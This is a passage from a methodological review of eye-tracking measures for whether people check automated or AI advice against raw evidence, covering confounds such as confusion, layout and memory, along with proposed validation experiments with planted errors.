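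The broader evidence is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and another in which it reduced dependence. *Offloading Score* (2026) nevertheless assumes that a shorter time limit increases reliance, and validates its measure of reliance by comparing coding tasks with one-hour and four-hour limits. These limits apply to the whole task, so people can still spend longer on some AI outputs than on others.

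It also matters whether time is short before or after the advice arrives. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, cites studies in which people relied on the AI more if they had little time to observe the situation before its advice arrived. Having enough time afterwards helped them evaluate the advice and made them less likely to follow it blindly. A study with a deadline should therefore state how long people can see the raw data before the advice appears, and record any looks at the data during that time.

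Time pressure changes eye movements even when people have no automated advice. In *Influence of Time Pressure on Successive Visual Searches* (Cambronero-Delgadillo, Körner and colleagues, 2025), people looked for a T among L shapes on one display and then on another. Under time pressure, they made fewer fixations overall, and their accuracy stayed high in the first search but fell in the second. If people read advice before turning to the raw data, a deadline might similarly affect how they examine the data more than how they read the advice, but this experiment can't establish that because it tested only search.

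Several recent eye-tracking experiments distinguish advice from evidence but do not vary the deadline. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) recorded 13 people playing a rescue game with and without guidance from a language model. With guidance, people's gaze shifted towards the chat panel. The researchers report that experts, defined as people who did well on tests of attention and visual search, kept scanning the game area to verify the guidance, while novices followed it more passively. Every trial had the same limit of 15 minutes or 1,000 moves. Victims lost health with each move rather than each second, so pausing to check the guidance did not harm them.

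In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the median share of fixation time on the advice area from 18.8% to 23.7%. The share on the shift plan, which users could use to check the advice, fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. The paper suggests that explanations reduced the need for manual checking. But when people can take as long as they like, a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less time. Someone who spent 71.2% of 60 seconds on the plan without explanations, and 63.5% of 67 seconds with them, would have looked at it for about 43 seconds in both cases. If viewing time were fixed, extra seconds on the explanation would leave less time for looking at anything else.

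The chest X-ray experiment by Han and colleagues also had separate areas for the advice and the image, but no deadline. The researchers put pressure on some participants by telling them that a mistake could delay treatment, but this had no significant effect on the number of switches between the advice and the image (p = 0.395). The researchers did not ask whether participants felt that more was at stake, so the warning may have been too weak.

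No eye-tracking experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied a deadline while recording looks at the advice and the evidence separately. The opening example could be adapted to do this:

| Condition | Messages a minute | Time for each | Tracking task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 6 s | Easy |
| Shorter deadline | 10 | 3 s | Easy |
| More messages | 20 | 3 s | Easy |
| Harder tracking | 10 | 6 s | Hard |

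Comparing the baseline with the shorter deadline isolates the effect of the time available. Comparing the shorter deadline with the condition that has more messages isolates the effect of the number of messages, and comparing the baseline with harder tracking isolates the effect of the competing task. Doubling the pace from 10 to 20 messages a minute would change both the number of messages and the time for each.

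Deadlines also need to suit the participants. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* describes experiments that gave everyone the same limit and others that based each person's limit on their untimed performance. If two people normally take 2.5 and 5 seconds to respond to a message, a 3-second limit puts pressure only on the slower one. Limiting each person to a fixed share of their usual time, such as 70%, would put more equal pressure on both. Pilot data are essential for setting these limits. In Han and colleagues' experiment, trials with wrong advice took roughly 6.5 to 8 seconds, judging from the average switch counts and rates, so a 10-second limit would probably have had little effect on most of them.

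## Testing whether an index measures verification

People can look back and forth between advice and raw data for reasons other than checking, and they can look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows. A researcher needs to know what else affects a switch count, a row probability or an entropy before using it as a measure of verification.

### Confusion

A user who doesn't understand a message may look at the gauges to work out what it means, then reread it. Weng and colleagues cite usability research that treats back-and-forth looking as a sign of uncertainty. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) supports this with an experiment in which 30 people chose the better of two AI-generated images and rated their confidence in each choice. They switched between the images 0.38 times a second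 when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high. The number of switches identified high-confidence choices with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common answer. Participants were comparing two options, so none of their switches was a check of advice against evidence.

Conversely, rereading to confirm or connect ideas can be mistaken for a sign of difficulty. *From Gaze to Guidance* (Danry, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant that used readers' gaze to work out where they needed help, and five of the 36 participants reported that it made this mistake. One said that they had reread the parts they understood best. The researchers had prompted the assistant to search for difficulties, which may have made these mistakes more common, but it could not have determined from the gaze record alone why someone was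 rereading.

One solution is to let people report confusion when it happens. *A Neural Architecture for Detecting Confusion in Eye-tracking Data* (2020) uses recordings of 136 people who compared rental homes on an interactive chart and could click a button labelled "I am confused". They later confirmed their reports while watching replays. They reported confusion in 112 of 5,440 tasks (2%), which leaves out any confusion they didn't notice or bother to report. *Predicting Confusion from Eye-Tracking Data with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), which uses the same recordings, lists the number of transitions between areas among the available gaze features, and a verification study might count those same transitions as checks.

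Switching probably reflects confusion if the user reports being confused, can't restate the message afterwards, or looks back and forth repeatedly without reading the gauges that bear on the message. To check for confusion, a researcher can give the same advice in plainer words and teach people beforehand what each message means. If this reduces switching but leaves coverage and error detection unchanged, the extra switches came from confusion.

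An unsure user has a good reason to check the advice, so confusion and verification can occur together. A researcher should therefore not delete every episode in which the user reports confusion.

### Hard-to-read displays

Poor design can also increase switching. Weng and colleagues describe a study by Goldberg and Kotval in which a badly organised interface led to more fixations and a denser transition matrix, meaning that users made more of the possible gaze shifts between areas. If a redesign makes the gauges smaller, users may need to look twice to read a value they used to read in one look.

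Long fixations on a gauge, immediate returns to it, and mistakes when people read it aloud are signs that the gauge is hard to read. If people switch between the advice and the gauge more often because the gauge is small, the switches should increase about equally for correct and wrong advice, since the advice doesn't affect how readable the gauge is.

A reading test without advice is the control. The message box names a gauge, and the user reports its value. Suppose people need an average of 1.1 looks per correct reading with the old display and 1.6 with the new one. Switches could then rise by 45% with the new display even if people checked the aid's advice as often as before.

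Displaying the aid's output on top of the evidence can change gaze in less predictable ways. In the pilot study of chest X-rays mentioned earlier, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers looked at more of the lungs when the computer's marks were visible. The same article describes a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues in which readers looked at less of the breast with AI support but were more accurate. The studies used different images and aids, so their results do not conflict, but a change in how much of an image people look at is not enough to show that they checked the advice more or less.

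### Forgetting

People often look at something again because it is easier than remembering it. Melnik, Schüler and colleagues (2018), in *The World as an External Memory*, had 20 people copy a model made of eight blocks that was visible only while they looked at it. They looked at the model an average of 7.9 times per trial. When the researchers added a delay of 0.7 seconds before the model appeared, the average fell to 5.2, although the number of blocks was the same. People also took 2.9 seconds longer, not counting the delays, apparently because memorising more blocks at a time was slower.

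Rereading a forgotten message adds switches in the same way, and some people may do it more than others in every session. *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour* (Kumle, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from 220 people who did a copying task in virtual reality. Some consistently relied on memory more than others, and scores on standard tests of memory capacity and attentional control could not simply explain the difference. A user's high switch count may therefore reflect a general habit of looking things up again.

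Task demands also affect how often people look back. *Refixation behavior in naturalistic viewing* describes an experiment in which people sorted virtual bricks and looked back at them more often when the sorting rule was unpredictable and there was more to remember. Some repeated looks seem to have no immediate use. In *Just-in-Time Encoding Into Visual Working Memory Is Contingent Upon Constant Availability*, people copying a grid looked at the example several times per trial without then placing any items.

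Forgetting is a likely cause if the user switches repeatedly between one message and one gauge without looking at any new gauge, and does so more with longer messages. Researchers can test this by varying the message's length while keeping its claim and the necessary gauges the same. If longer messages produce more switches but no more coverage, the difference is due to memory. A short copying task on the same screen can also provide a baseline for each person to include in the analysis.

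### Layout

Tracking errors and stray moves occur between neighbouring areas, and distance also affects how people look. Kumle and colleagues placed the model either directly above the workspace or at 90 degrees to it, because people rely more on memory when looking back takes more effort. Moving the gauges further from the message may therefore reduce switching without making people more willing to accept unchecked advice.

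If people look from the message box to the gauges just as often when the message is unrelated to the gauges, that suggests a layout effect. To measure this, a researcher can mix in neutral messages of similar length that require a response, such as a request to confirm a code. Half of the participants should see the message box beside the gauges and half across the screen from them.

| | Message box beside the gauges | Message box across the screen |
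|---|---|---|
| Switches per real message | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Switches per neutral message | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Difference | 1.8 | 1.8 |

In this invented example, the raw count is 27% lower when the message box is further from the gauges, but real messages produce 1.8 more switches than neutral ones in both layouts. The difference between the raw counts is therefore due entirely to the layout. Real data are unlikely to be this clear-cut, because people also skip some deliberate checks when the gauges are further away.

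### Looking for support after deciding

A user may decide to accept the advice and only then look at the gauges, mainly for reassurance. Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022) studied this tendency in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*. People judged which of two patches contained more dots and rated their confidence, then could look at the patches again for several seconds before making a final choice. Comparing the patches required looking at both, but people spent longer on the one they had already chosen, especially if they were confident. The longer they looked at it, the less likely they were to change their minds.

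In a second experiment, the researchers sometimes controlled how long each patch was visible, often showing one three times as long as the other. When they did, longer viewing of the chosen patch no longer made people more likely to stick with it. The effect therefore depended on people choosing where to look, and unequal exposure to the evidence was not enough to produce it. The task highlighted the chosen patch throughout, which may have attracted some of the extra looks.

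Late looks are particularly hard to interpret. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that people divided their gaze about equally between the two images until about a second before responding. Their gaze then shifted towards the image they were about to choose, which received about 80% of the looks by the time they responded. Similarly, a user who looks at a gauge just before pressing the button may have already decided.

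The clearest sign of incomplete verification is that the user reads the gauges that fit the advice and skips those that could refute it. In the earlier example of a blocked oxygen valve, the user would look at the falling oxygen level but not at the tank. A switch count would include the look at the oxygen level, while coverage would show that the check was incomplete.

In a control experiment, participants can give a provisional decision as soon as the advice appears. Some then look at the gauges freely, while others see every necessary gauge for a fixed time. If the second group catches more of the aid's errors, selective looking probably contributed to the missed errors. If both groups miss the same number, the cause is more likely how people interpret or weigh the readings. Asking for a provisional decision may commit people to it, so a third group should do the task without one.

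### Looking without taking in

An index can also be too high because people look at the evidence without processing it. Duley and colleagues (1997) laid the automated gauges over the tracking task, so that people's gaze had to fall on them. People still detected problems less well under automation, which is hard to explain by their looking at another part of the screen. An eye tracker would have recorded plenty of gaze on the gauges, although people looking at the overlaid display may not have looked directly at the relevant gauge.

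Mumaw and Billman describe a flight simulator study in which Sarter and colleagues set a Boeing 747-400's automation to the wrong mode, so that the aircraft would not begin its descent at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots made sure the right mode was set in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the display of the wrong mode but did nothing. They may not have registered the mode, or they may have read it correctly without knowing what it would do. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

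Mumaw and Billman list several reasons why people may not be attending to what they are looking at. Pilots' minds wander during long periods of monitoring, and a pilot who is working out a complicated radio instruction may be looking at an unrelated display. People can also overlook something in plain view because they expect to see something else. Looking for longer does not ensure that they notice it. According to *The Art of Medicine*, missed findings in radiology are often in parts of the image where the gaze rested for longer.

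People can also be aware of information they have not looked at directly. Mumaw and Billman note that pilots can pick up changes in airspeed or altitude, and the other pilot's larger movements, in peripheral vision. If a user notices a gauge moving and only then looks at it, the gaze record includes the look but not the movement that prompted it. A researcher can rule out peripheral reading by showing each gauge's value only while the user looks at it, although this makes the task less like ordinary work.

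An index therefore needs support from other measures. Mumaw and Billman suggest control inputs and self-reports, and their full paper adds questions about values on a briefly hidden display and tests of what people know. The questions and tests identify different problems. A pilot who can't name the current mode has not taken it in or has forgotten it, while one who can name it but can't explain what it does needs better training. Telling either pilot to look at the display more often would not help much.

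The right action is strong evidence that someone noticed and understood the problem only if guessing is unlikely to produce it. A user who rejects 30% of messages at random will reject about 30% of the wrong ones.

### Does less looking mean more trust?

Researchers often assume that people who look at automation less trust it more. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust measures, describes this use of eye tracking but cautions that looks are informative about trust only when trust is relevant to what the person is doing. It also reports inconsistent results for measures based on the pattern of eye movements.

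The evidence on the amount of looking is mixed too. Lee and Gutzwiller (2025) reviewed 22 articles. About half found a negative relation between looking and trust, and the rest found none. Small samples could explain some of this. If the true correlation were −0.4 and every study had 24 participants, only about half would find a significant result. The relation may also exist in some tasks and not in others, and a count of significant results can't distinguish between these explanations. Even a correlation of −0.4 would mean that trust accounts for only 16% of the variation in looking, far too little to infer one person's trust from their gaze.

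The relation between trust and checking is likely to be weak. A busy user may distrust the aid and still have no time to check it. Checking can also build trust, since a user who checks 20 messages and finds them all correct learns that the aid works. And people can stay active while paying less attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, one participant said that after seeing the system do a good job, "then I become mindless". Others described approving commands without examining them. The study concludes that the amount of interaction is not in itself evidence of effective oversight.

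Entropy makes the inference even harder. *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) reported the link described earlier between higher entropy and trust in the alarm's performance. It found no such link for process-based trust, which concerns how the automation works, or for purpose-based trust, which concerns what its designers intended it to do.

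Performance-based trust was positively correlated with scanning entropy, whereas we would expect a negative correlation if random scanning were a sign of distrust. But this doesn't show that trust makes people scan more randomly. People who find the tracking task easy may have more time to look around and more opportunity to see that the alarm is useful. Differences in workload could also produce the correlation, because harder tracking lowered both entropy and trust in related experiments. An analysis that mixes easy and hard conditions could therefore find a positive correlation even if trust and entropy were unrelated within each condition.

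Even if the areas of interest had separated the alarm from the gauges, the direction of the correlation between trust and gaze transition entropy (GTE) would have depended on how often people checked. In the simple checking model, GTE peaks when people check a little under half of the messages. If greater trust made people check less, GTE would tend to rise with trust among those who check most messages and fall with trust among those who check few. Researchers who want to study trust should ask people about it and measure checking separately.

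### A validation experiment

An easy first test is to tell people how often to check. They might check three out of every ten messages in one block, six in another and nine in a third. In the simple model, the row probability from A to R would rise with the rate of checking, from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, while GTE would fall from 0.38 to 0.37 to 0.16 bits. An index that fails this test cannot measure how often people check, but one that passes still needs a harder test, because people can follow the instruction by glancing at the gauges without reading them.

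The harder test is to plant wrong outputs among correct ones and see who catches them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a useful model for this, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Planted errors can therefore reveal large differences between people, which a validation test needs. However, a 30% error rate may be much higher than in real use, and could make people check more once they notice it.

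A version for the gauges could work as follows:

1. Prepare 100 cases, each with a list of the gauges needed to verify the diagnosis. Write one correct and one wrong diagnosis for each case, and make sure the gauges clearly contradict the wrong one. A separate group without the aid should diagnose the cases first, to show that people can do so from the gauges alone.
2. Give each participant ten practice cases with correct advice, then the 100 cases with ten wrong diagnoses among them. Use ten versions of the experiment, so that every case has the wrong diagnosis in exactly one version.
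3. Calculate coverage, dwell time on the gauges and the index within the decision window.
4. After a few randomly chosen cases, hide the display as soon as the user responds and ask what particular gauges showed. Include correct diagnoses, so that the question doesn't reveal an error.
5. Record how many wrong diagnoses each person rejects, and also how many correct ones.

The questions in step 4 may encourage people to read the gauges more carefully. Mumaw and Billman warn of this problem with any task that people would not do at work. Giving the questions to only half of the participants would show how much the questions change checking.

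### Predicting detection beyond dwell time

Every switch to the gauges adds some dwell time, so an index may predict error detection only because it rises with dwell time. A suitable model for the wrong diagnoses, with user and case terms like those in the earlier count model, is

log odds of detection = b₀ + b₁ × dwell + b₂ × index + user(i) + case(j).

The index passes if b₂ is clearly in the expected direction and large enough to matter, and if including the index improves predictions for participants whose data were not used to fit the model. The equation should not include coverage, because if the index works by reflecting coverage, adding coverage could make a good index look useless. A separate analysis can test how closely the index follows coverage.

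The model should use each person's average dwell time and average index from the cases where the aid was right, because in the cases where it was wrong, detecting the error can itself make people look more.

The invented results below come from 200 wrong diagnoses and show an index that fails. The table divides participants by their dwell time and number of switches on correct diagnoses.

| | Few switches | Many switches |
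|---|---|---|
| Short dwell on the gauges | 32 of 80 detected (40%) | 8 of 20 detected (40%) |
| Long dwell on the gauges | 14 of 20 detected (70%) | 56 of 80 detected (70%) |
| Total | 46 of 100 detected (46%) | 64 of 100 detected (64%) |

People who switch more between the advice and the raw data detect more errors overall, but among people with similar dwell times, those who switch more don't detect more errors. The switch count therefore doesn't help predict error detection once dwell time is known, and dwell time is easier to calculate. A paper that reported only the overall relationship might present the switch count as a valid measure of verification.

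An index is also less credible if it rises as much for neutral messages as for real ones, or if it predicts error detection only when the message box is beside the gauges. The same is true if it predicts detection when calculated from cases where the advice was wrong but not from cases where it was correct, which would suggest that people switched more because they had already found the error.

If the index follows coverage closely but does not predict detection, the answers to the questions in step 4 become important. People may have looked at every necessary gauge without taking in the readings, as some did in the AutoCAMS experiments. The index would then be a valid measure of where people looked, but not evidence that they would catch the aid's mistakes.

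A nonsignificant result doesn't necessarily mean the index has failed. If nearly everyone opens all the necessary gauges, coverage hardly varies and no index can predict much from it. The sample may also be too small. Detecting a correlation of 0.35 between people's index and their detection rate with 80% power takes about 60 participants, and detecting a correlation of 0.20 takes nearly 200. Ten wrong diagnoses per person also give only a rough estimate of each person's detection rate. Someone who would catch 70% of errors in the long run will usually catch between five and nine out of ten, and this noise weakens any correlation.

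The researcher should decide in advance how large an effect would make the index useful. Suppose the smallest useful effect is a 20% increase in the odds of detecting a planted error for a typical difference in the index between people. An estimate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from −5% to 10%, would rule out a useful effect. The same estimate with an interval from −40% to 75% would be inconclusive, and the researcher would need more participants or more planted errors.
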